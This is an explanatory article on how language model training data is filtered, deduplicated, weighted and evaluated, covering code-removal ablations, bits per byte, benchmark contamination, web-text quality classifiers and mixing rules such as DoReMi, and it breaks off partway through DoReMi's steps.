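# Training Data Selection for Language Models: Filtering, Mixing, and the Effects of Leaving Out Code and Mathematics

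## What is a training mix, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so that the text that really comes next gets a higher probability. Training data selection means choosing the training text and its proportions. No developer can train on everything, and the choice shapes what the finished model can do. Researchers also use data selection in experiments, training one model with a subject and another without it to see which abilities change. Code has drawn particular attention because of what Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, call anecdotal evidence that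 training on code improves models at tasks unrelated to programming.

Before a model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) counted about 0.29 tokens per byte in 825 gibibytes of English text, so a token averaged a little under three and a half characters. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

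Developers sort training text into domains, such as web pages, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. The training mix is the set of domains and their weights, where a domain's weight is the share of training tokens that comes from it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents the weights as probabilities that add up to one, each being the chance that the next piece of training text is drawn from that domain. A domain's weight can differ from its share of the raw text. Wikipedia makes up 0.8 percent of the Pile's raw text but has a weight of 1.5 percent, because Gao and colleagues included it three times in each pass over the whole collection. A full pass over a domain's unique text is called an epoch. GitHub code, which gets one epoch, makes up 11.5 percent of the raw text but has a weight of 7.6 percent.

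Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is next-token prediction on such a mix. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mix, usually with a lower learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The model then trains further on long documents. In post-training, the last stage, a model learns from examples of good answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct output.

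### Filtering, mixing and scheduling

Filtering means choosing which documents to keep. A developer might drop spam, duplicates, or pages that get a low score from a quality classifier, a small model that grades documents. Mixing means choosing how much of the training budget each domain receives, and scheduling means choosing when the model trains on each domain. Chen and colleagues distinguish static mixes, which stay the same throughout training, from dynamic ones, which change along the way.

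People confuse these decisions partly because one tool can serve two of them. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate their treatment of web pages with a curve in which the lowest-scoring 40 percent are discarded and the top 5 percent are repeated seven times. This both filters the pages and changes their weights. Filtering can also increase repetition. If a developer discards half of the code but leaves its weight in the mix unchanged, the model trains on the remaining half twice as often.

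The schedule can vary even when the overall weights stay the same. In a run of 1 trillion tokens with 20 percent code, for example, the developer can hold code at 20 percent throughout, or use 15 percent for the first 900 billion tokens and 65 percent for the last 100 billion. Both runs contain 200 billion tokens of code, so a table of overall weights would be the same for both.

### Taking code out of a mix

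The number of epochs for a domain is its weight times the token budget, divided by its unique tokens. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a budget of 1 trillion training tokens and sets weights of 75 percent for web pages, 20 percent for code and 5 percent for mathematics. The developer has 2 trillion unique tokens of web pages, 100 billion of code and 20 billion of mathematics. The web pages get 750 billion over 2 trillion, or 0.375 epochs, so most of the web text goes unused. Code gets 2 epochs and mathematics 2.5. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead calculates a domain's weight from its unique tokens and epochs. For example, unique code equal to 10 percent of the budget, used for 2 epochs, has a weight of 20 percent.

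If the developer had instead sampled every domain in proportion to its size, each would get about 0.47 epochs, and mathematics would make up less than 1 percent of training. Data gets repeated because small domains are given heavy weights. Real mixes repeat a lot of data. For example, Olmo 3 repeats 137 billion tokens of code to reach 409 billion.

To measure how the code affects the model, the developer would usually run an ablation, an experiment that trains models the same way except that one ingredient is removed or changed. There are two ways to remove code, and they produce different models.

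| | With code | Without code, fixed budget | Without code, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 750B tokens, 0.375 epochs | 937.5B tokens, 0.47 epochs | 750B tokens, 0.375 epochs |
| Code | 200B tokens, 2 epochs | none | none |
| Mathematics | 50B tokens, 2.5 epochs | 62.5B tokens, 3.1 epochs | 50B tokens, 2.5 epochs |
| Total | 1,000B tokens | 1,000B tokens | 800B tokens |

In a fixed-budget comparison, the total stays at 1 trillion tokens, so other text has to replace the code. If the developer divides code's 20 percent among the other sources in proportion to their weights, web text rises to 93.75 percent of the mix and mathematics to 6.25 percent. Removing code therefore also adds 12.5 billion tokens of mathematics, an increase of a quarter, and all of them repeat text the model has already seen. If the code-free model is just as good at arithmetic, the extra mathematics may have offset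 a loss from removing code. The developer could avoid this by giving the whole 20 percent to web text, which leaves mathematics at 50 billion tokens.

In an additive comparison, the amount of other text stays the same, so the model without code trains on fewer tokens, 800 billion. Its percentages are again 93.75 and 6.25, so a reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell which comparison the developer made.

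Petty and colleagues used both designs with models of about 374 million parameters. Their fixed-budget ("competitive") models each trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90 percent were code. Their additive models each trained on 132 billion tokens of ordinary language, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They acknowledge a weakness in each design. At a fixed budget, a model given a lot of code has trained on little language, and may fail a task because it cannot understand the prompt. In the additive design, the models with code trained on more tokens in total, and so used more computation.

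The choice of comparison can determine whether code appears to help or hurt. Suppose, in the invented example, that the 800-billion-token model scores 40 percent on some test, the code-free model with the full trillion scores 42, and the model with code scores 41. Code then produces a one-point gain in the additive comparison and a one-point loss in the fixed-budget comparison. Both results are correct, because adding code helped, but adding the same amount of other text helped more. Petty and colleagues dealt with this by also training language-only models with the same total tokens as each additive mix. They criticize some earlier work for lacking this control, including a comparison of two Chinese models in which the one with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the one without on about 26.5 billion.

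Code and ordinary text are hard to separate completely. Petty and colleagues point out that program files contain comments in ordinary English, and that web text keeps some code even after cleaning. A model trained without the code domain has therefore usually still seen some code. It also matters whether a study removes only pure code, meaning standalone program text, or also mixed code and text, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages where explanation surrounds the program.

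### Bits per byte

The most direct measure of a mix is how well a model trained on it predicts text that was not in its training data. Researchers set documents aside for this before training. Gao and colleagues held out 0.1 percent of the Pile for validation and another 0.1 percent for testing, with each set larger than a gibibyte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 held-out documents from web pages, books, papers, Reddit, code and other sources.

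If a model gives a probability of one in eight to the token that really came next, that token costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A better guess costs fewer. Summing these costs over a text and dividing by its length in bytes gives bits per byte, and lower is better. Training software usually reports the average loss per token in natural logarithms, which converts as follows:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

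At the Pile's 0.293 tokens per byte, a loss of 2 nats per token is about 0.85 bits per byte. A model whose tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token would be higher even if it predicted the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens corrects for this.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, although Gao and colleagues preferred it for its "invariance to different tokenization schemes". In untrained models that give every token the same probability, a larger vocabulary means more bits per token and fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared trained models that had the same layers and documents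 but different tokenizers, and found that bits per byte on a benchmark's own text explained less than a tenth of the variation in benchmark scores. This is a problem for comparisons between published models, but much less of one for an ablation, where every model normally uses the same tokenizer.

The choice of held-out text matters when measuring the effect of leaving out code. A model trained without code will predict code badly, as expected, so its results on other domains are more informative. Averaging over a mixed held-out set can obscure those results, because the more code the set contains, the worse the code-free model scores.

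### Benchmark scores

Most claims about abilities rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five come up again and again:

- HumanEval has 164 programming problems. A solution counts if it passes a set of unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).
- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
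- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) scores them by exact match with the final answer.
- HellaSwag asks for the right ending to a short description of a scene, out of several.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, abstract algebra among them.

Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options yields about 25 percent accuracy, and Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models get 23 percent on MMLU by always picking the first option. Small models often score near that level, or near zero on mathematics and code, whatever their training mix. This makes it hard to compare mixes by accuracy when developers use small models as proxies for a large one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore score small models by bits per byte on the correct answer, which can improve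 well before the model starts getting answers right.

Scores are also noisy. Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two mixes is about three problems. For a model that solves 30 percent of the problems, the random choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the corresponding error is about 0.65 points. Random variation between training runs adds to this error, which is why Petty and colleagues trained five models for each mix.

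Researchers can report a change in accuracy in percentage points or as a relative change, and they do not always specify which. A rise from 20 to 25 percent is a gain of 5 percentage points and a relative gain of 25 percent, while a rise from 2 to 3 percent is a gain of one point and a relative gain of 50 percent. Petty and colleagues describe an "accuracy increase of 14.7%" on a task of turning sentences into logical formulas. This figure is the slope of a fitted line, and it means a difference of 14.7 percentage points between training on no code and training only on code. For a model that starts at 10 percent accuracy, that would be a relative gain of 147 percent.

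### Contamination

A benchmark score measures ability only if the model has not already seen the questions with their answers. When test questions get into the training text, the benchmark is contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four public base models, meaning models before post-training, by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other test questions that were not in its input. Across the test sets, it reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval and 80 percent of GSM8K, including the answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowers its GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2 percent, which may understate its ability because it might have solved some of them without having memorized them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9 percent of HumanEval and under 1 percent of GSM8K, so comparing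 the two models' raw scores would reveal little about their training mixes.

To test the effect of such copies, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training text. Accuracy barely changed with up to about 10 copies, but jumped to its maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, so the models had memorized solutions and learned no mathematics from them. Loss on the test set was far more sensitive. For almost all of the models, a single copy pushed it below the lowest value the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could reach. Bits per byte on benchmark answers can therefore be misleading even when there is too little contamination to noticeably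 change accuracy.

Leaking a benchmark into the training data does not always raise scores on it. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their mid-training data, and their model scored higher on the benchmark after they removed it. They repeat an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

Ablations can mislead because copies of a benchmark's questions tend to appear in the same sources as the domain it tests. HumanEval uses handwritten problems because GitHub already contained solutions to problems from many other sources. A researcher who removes GitHub may also remove leaked answers, and then mistake the loss of memorized answers for a loss of skill. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked for this in a study of document selection. It deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words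 with a benchmark, 0.13 percent of the total, then repeated the selection and retrained its 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on 70 billion tokens. Accuracy changed no more than it does between any two runs, so copied test questions could not explain the advantage of its selection method over random choice.

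## How is raw web text filtered into training data?

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots that has grown since 2007. It stores pages as HTML, the markup that controls how a browser displays them. Developers extract the readable text from each page, identify the language, apply hand-written rules, remove duplicates, score what is left with a quality classifier and delete benchmark answers. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested most of these steps one at a time while building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English dataset from the company Hugging Face. For each choice, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data. Developers of newer pipelines try to beat FineWeb and DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), another 2024 dataset, built by a large group of universities and companies.

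### Extracting the text

Minhas and Nigam (2026), in *Pulpie*, found that 70 percent of the blocks on a typical web page hold navigation, ads, sidebars, footers and other boilerplate. Programs called extractors try to remove it and keep the rest. jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, link density and share of common function words. Trafilatura has broader rules meant to keep lists, tables and comments as well, and resiliparse uses simpler rules that run faster. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus in it, and a model trained on trafilatura's output did better than one trained on that text.

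Developers have mostly treated the extractors as interchangeable because models trained on their output get similar benchmark scores. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran DCLM's filters on the output of all three and found that 61 percent of the surviving pages passed with only one extractor. They then kept every page that passed with any extractor, using a slightly looser quality threshold for trafilatura and jusText. The same pool yielded 662 billion tokens, up 71 percent from 386 billion with resiliparse alone, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. Another round of deduplication reduced the gain to 58 percent.

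The choice of extractor also affects scores on pages with tables or code. jusText generally drops tables, and trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of their cells. Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables, mixed them with DCLM text at a weight of 20 percent, and trained 7-billion-parameter models. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the model scored 11.9 percent when the pages were extracted with resiliparse, 3.7 percent with trafilatura and 1.6 percent with jusText. A model trained for twice as long without any of these pages scored 1.1 percent, so the table pages extracted with jusText barely helped on this task. In a similar test on pages with code, jusText lowered HumanEval scores by up to 3.6 percentage points. That difference is only about six problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the result for tables.

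A pipeline that handles only HTML also misses every PDF in the crawl. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes a separate pipeline that recovered about 3 trillion tokens from PDFs. It downloaded truncated files again and used optical character recognition where needed.

### Language and hand-written rules

A language classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues use fastText, a library for small, fast classifiers that average numerical representations of a text's words and compute a probability from the average. They keep a page if the probability of English is at least 0.65. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, sets the threshold at 0.3.

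FineWeb's first rules block known adult sites and drop pages with too few words, too few common words or too much repetition. They left about 36 trillion tokens across the 96 snapshots. Penedo and colleagues also tested the rules of C4, an older and smaller dataset, because models trained on it still scored higher on HellaSwag. Deleting every line that lacks closing punctuation helped more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30 percent of the tokens. The other rules, including one that drops pages with curly brackets, together helped more and removed only about 7 percent, so FineWeb uses them and leaves out the punctuation rule.

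### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears at many addresses and in many snapshots. To find identical copies, a program computes a hash of each document, a short number that depends on all of its text, and compares the hashes. Most copies differ slightly, for instance in a date or a menu, and so have different hashes. Developers find these with a fuzzy method called MinHash. In FineWeb's version it works as follows:

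1. Cut each document into all its overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together.
2. Apply a hash function to every run in a document and keep only the lowest value. Any run in the two documents together is equally likely to have the lowest value, and the two minimums match only if that run is a shared one. The chance of a match is therefore *s*.
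3. Repeat with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers stand for each document, however long it is.
4. Divide the numbers into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group.
5. Put documents that are linked by such matches into one cluster, keep one at random and delete the others.

The chance of catching a pair of documents with similarity *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5 percent when *s* is 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and more than 99.9 percent at 0.9. The grouping thus turns a gradual measure into a fairly sharp cutoff, and a program can look for matching groups without comparing every document with every other.

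Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all the snapshots against one another, starting with the newest, so an old page was removed if a newer snapshot held a near copy. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. They then examined a 2013 snapshot, where the procedure had kept about 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. They removed the duplicates within the discarded part, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on each part. The model trained on the discarded text did better, and the kept text contained more ads, keyword lists and broken formatting. A likely reason is that useful pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so text found only in an old snapshot is more likely to be junk. Penedo and colleagues then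 deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

FineWeb's developers also used the two versions of the 2013 snapshot to design new rules. They computed more than 50 statistics on the better and the worse text, picked those that differed most, and tested 16 thresholds in training runs. Three became filtering rules in FineWeb. The rules remove a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. A program listing or a table can easily fail the rules on punctuation and short lines.

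Deduplicating snapshots separately leaves a page in the dataset once for each snapshot that captured it. Su and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, consists of near-duplicates. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, but only about 0.2 trillion are unique. Training on 1 trillion tokens from it therefore goes through the unique text about five times, which a developer may miss because 1 trillion tokens is less than one epoch of the full dataset.

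### How a quality classifier works

Developers can use rules to detect broken formatting, but not to distinguish clear explanations from poor ones. To filter for quality, they choose examples of good text, train a small model to recognize similar text, and keep the pages that score above a threshold.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the model wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Since a model of that size is too slow to rate the whole web, they trained a faster substitute. An embedding model converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression predicts the rating from those numbers. The researchers fitted the regression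 on 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000, where it separated pages rated 3 or higher from the rest with an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 accounts for both missed pages and false alarms. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, and keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

After training on 350 billion tokens, a model scored 37 percent on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu and 33 percent with FineWeb. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it scored 57 percent with FineWeb-Edu and 46 percent with FineWeb. The gain was larger on ARC, which tests the kind of knowledge the prompt described. Such filtering can weaken other abilities. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with a version that (with a looser threshold) had four times as many tokens. FineWeb-Edu did better on the harder ARC questions (48.0 against 44.7 percent)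 but worse on HellaSwag (70.7 against 75.4 percent), and the two versions had the same average over ten benchmarks.

DCLM's classifier is a fastText model trained without ratings. It learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good example: instructions with answers, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A page scores well if its wording resembles a helpful answer, and DCLM keeps roughly the top tenth of pages. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), DCLM showed that such classifiers matter more than any other part of the pipeline. The survey also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM's data reached 64 percent on MMLU with 40 percent less computation than the previous best.

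As a finished dataset, DCLM looks far better than FineWeb-Edu. Su and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 73 percent of them from the dataset under test, and got MMLU scores of 53.4 with DCLM and 42.9 with FineWeb-Edu. Little of this gap seems to come from the classifiers. When they applied both classifiers to the same 13 snapshots, the scores were 56.0 with DCLM's classifier and 55.4 with FineWeb-Edu's. The finished datasets also differ in extraction, rules and size, and at this budget training goes through FineWeb-Edu's unique text more than three times.

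The two classifiers work about equally well but choose mostly different pages. In one snapshot, Su and colleagues counted 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, and both classifiers rated only 10.1 percent of these highly. So each classifier discards a lot of text that is about as useful as the text it keeps.

### Removing benchmark answers

Some developers also delete documents that overlap with benchmarks, usually those that share a run of 13 words with a test question or answer. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that this removed 13.66 billion tokens from a collection of 25.25 trillion for the open model Marin. Su and colleagues skipped this step and note that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM were also released without it. They argue that no method is agreed on, and that contamination probably does not explain the differences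 between these datasets, since DCLM's developers found that removing the overlaps raised MMLU scores.

Exact matching misses test questions that have been reworded. This is a bigger problem when developers use language models to rewrite web pages, because a paraphrased question may no longer share 13 consecutive words with the original. Checking for overlaps before rewriting the pages avoids some of these misses.

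### Several classifiers, and rewriting

Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC to recover good text that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu throw away. They combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own, modeled on FineWeb-Edu's, each using ratings from a different language model. Each classifier sorts the documents into 20 bins of equal size, and a document keeps the best of its three results, so one high score is enough. The combination counted 25 percent of tokens as high quality, compared with 9 to 14 percent for any one classifier. Models trained on the larger selection did slightly better, averaging 59.4, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for the single-classifier selections.

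Su and colleagues tested whether high-scoring text was more useful. For each bin, they took a model that was 70 percent of the way through its training and continued for another 50 billion tokens, with that bin making up 34 percent of the data. They then sorted the bins into five quality levels by the resulting benchmark scores. They also stopped applying the hand-written rules to high-scoring pages, because the rules had been deleting 18 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. With this change, the MMLU score was 57.5 instead of 54.1, and the average on other tasks barely moved.

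Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, then rewrote both the worst and the best pages. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. It turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality text into about 1.5 trillion tokens of Wikipedia-style passages, questions with answers, condensed versions, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. Su and colleagues fed it the documents in short segments because it oversimplified longer ones. They also deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version" from its output.

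Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell by about a point. The baseline model saw the same high-quality pages eight times, and replacing four of those repetitions with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation from earlier experiments, in which a model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same words often could not answer questions about it, but could after training on varied wordings. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the test format, since some of the generated questions are multiple-choice. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the original.

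The table shows the sizes of the finished datasets and the scores that Su and colleagues measured after 1 trillion tokens of training. Nemotron-CC-HQ is a subset with only the highest-scoring real text and the generated questions and answers.

| Dataset | Tokens (trillions) | Unique real tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, looser threshold | 5.4 | 1.1 | 42.4 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
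| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 76.6 | 60.1 |

The lowest and highest averages differ by seven points, which is more than the architecture change tested in *Physics of Language Models* raised scores on the same tasks. For that reason, all 64 of the paper's models train on the same dataset, Nemotron-CC-HQ.

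Rewriting is now a routine part of filtering. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, a public recipe for producing similar data, makes it the last step, after extraction, deduplication and classification. Some developers have added the checks that Nemotron-CC lacked. In the mid-training pipeline described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model turns source documents into new text or exercises. Other models and automatic tests then compare the results with the sources, and the pipeline accepts, repairs or discards each one. Selection can also start before pages are downloaded. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes Craw4LLM, a crawler that estimates which addresses will be most useful for pretraining and visits those first. It achieved over 95 percent of the performance of an ideal selection after visiting 21 percent of the addresses.

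### Curation from a written specification

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) merges extraction and filtering. A language model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-language description of what makes training data useful, then either converts the page into training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Nemotron-CC is the harder comparison because DCLM discards about nine-tenths of its pages by design.

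The extra text did not reduce quality. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and evaluated them on two sets of tests. Generative Curation gave lower bits per byte than both older datasets, by up to 12.9 percent. A reduction of that size would take a model from 0.85 bits per byte to 0.74.

Running a large language model over billions of pages is expensive. According to Minhas and Nigam, cleaning 1 billion pages costs about $159,000 even with Dripper, a 600-million-parameter model built for extraction, and $7,900 with the open-source alternative they developed. Liang therefore distilled the large curator model by training small models to imitate its decisions. The small models form a cascade, in which faster models handle the easy pages and leave the harder ones to slower models. The cascade consists of a fastText classifier and two neural networks with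 26 million and 68 million parameters, and it matches the large model on 94.6 percent of decisions about which pages to keep.

The cascade's data was even better than the large model's, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent for the two larger model sizes. This is surprising because the cascade imitates the large model. One possible reason is that the cascade uses less compute per page, so it can process many more pages and give the trained model more fresh text. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, almost three times the size of Nemotron-CC, and released code and models to reproduce it.

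### How a quality filter changes the mix

A quality filter also changes how much of the web text covers each subject, even if the developer doesn't change the domain weights. A subject's new share is its old share times the fraction of its pages that pass, divided by the fraction of all pages that pass. If programming tutorials make up 2 percent of the web text, and a filter keeps 30 percent of them but only 9 percent of all pages, their share rises to 6.7 percent. A table of domain weights would not show this, because all of the text still counts as web pages.

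Penedo and colleagues measured such a shift by grouping 50,000 documents from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu into 100 topics. Education, history, culture and politics took up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate took up a smaller share.

Models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu also differed in how well they predicted other kinds of text. The FineWeb model was better on general web pages, Reddit, 4chan and a collection of tweets compiled to study African American English, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. This complicates experiments that leave out code. If the web text in a mix comes from FineWeb-Edu, removing the separate code domain probably removes a smaller share of the model's exposure to programming than it would with plain FineWeb.

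A developer can limit the shift by filtering each kind of text against its own standard. Marin, for example, uses separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, as Held explains.

### The case against strict filtering

Large training runs need more text than a strict filter leaves. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. Getting 7.2 trillion tokens from DCLM would mean using its unique text about seven times, and FineWeb-Edu's would have to be used 36 times. They cite earlier research in which repeating text helped less after about four epochs. Their model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. But its average over ten tasks was only half a point higher, and the two models differed in more than their web text.

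The evidence favors strict filtering for short training runs. At 1 trillion tokens, a model trained on the small Nemotron-CC-HQ subset scored six points higher on MMLU than one trained on the full dataset. How strict a filter should be therefore depends on how much text the run will use. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern at a smaller scale: the extra pages gained by combining extractors helped more when there was less text available relative to the training budget.

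Every filter also reflects its designer's idea of good text. Hugging Face defined educational text as grade-school and middle-school material, and DCLM treated resemblance to popular Reddit answers as a sign of good writing. Both checked their choices against benchmarks, most of which test school knowledge and common sense. A filter can do well on these benchmarks while making the model worse at things they leave out, such as dialects, informal writing or commercial subjects. Generative Curation still has this problem, but it puts the designer's preferences in a document that others can read and dispute.

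### How much progress has come from data?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better models. They took a public dataset and a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2.

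The newer data made training an estimated 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it an estimated 3.7 times as efficient. A model trained on the 2025 data therefore needed about a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as one trained on the 2019 data. The two improvements were mostly independent, and adding their effects accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

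These figures are for runs of up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 15-trillion-token Nemotron-CC run took about 70,000 times as many. The scores come from ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and developers have tuned recent web filters on similar tests, which probably makes the newer datasets look better than they are. Patel and Han add that the main value of better model recipes may have been to make very large runs possible, which an experiment with small runs cannot measure.

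They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Their experiment could not test this. If they used the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest runs had about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is big enough to supply those tokens without repetition, so none of these models would have run short of text, however strict the filter.

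## How are the proportions of a mix chosen?

Developers of early large models set domain weights by judgment. GPT-3's developers, for example, raised Wikipedia's weight because they thought its text was especially good (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *RegMix*). A developer can also train models on several candidate mixes and keep the mix whose model scores best on benchmarks. Google tuned the weights for GLaM and PaLM on benchmark tasks, but Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) warn in *DoReMi* that this may take thousands of training runs and produce a mix that suits only those tasks.

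Some rules need no training runs, only the size of each domain. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes several. Sampling can be proportional to size or uniform, with the same weight for every domain. Temperature sampling falls between the two. If *p*ᵢ is a domain's share of the raw text, its weight is

*p*ᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more equal. Developers of multilingual models have used values from 1.43 to 3.33 to give more weight to languages with less data. UniMax, another rule, divides the budget as evenly as possible without using any domain's data more than a set number of times. The table applies these rules to the earlier hypothetical developer, who has 2 trillion tokens of web pages, 100 billion of code, 20 billion of mathematics and a budget of 1 trillion.

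| Rule | Web | Code | Mathematics | Epochs of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 94.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Temperature of 2 | 75.6% | 16.9% | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| UniMax, at most 4 epochs | 52% | 40% | 8% | 4 |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

The weights these rules give to code differ by a factor of eight, and none of the rules is based on what a model learns from the text. They take almost no compute and work reasonably well, so researchers use them as baselines. To do better, developers train small proxy models and use the results to choose a mix for the large model.

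### DoReMi

DoReMi raises the weight of domains where a small model still has the most to learn. It needs no benchmarks, and works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mix, such as the dataset's default.
2. Start a second model of the same size, the proxy, with equal weights for all domains. At each step, take a batch with the same amount of text from every domain, and subtract the reference model's loss on each token from the proxy's. Count negative differences as zero. The average over a domain's tokens is its excess loss.
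3. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(excess loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Mix in a very small uniform share so that no weight reaches zero. Update the proxy's parameters, with each domain counting in proportion to its new weight.
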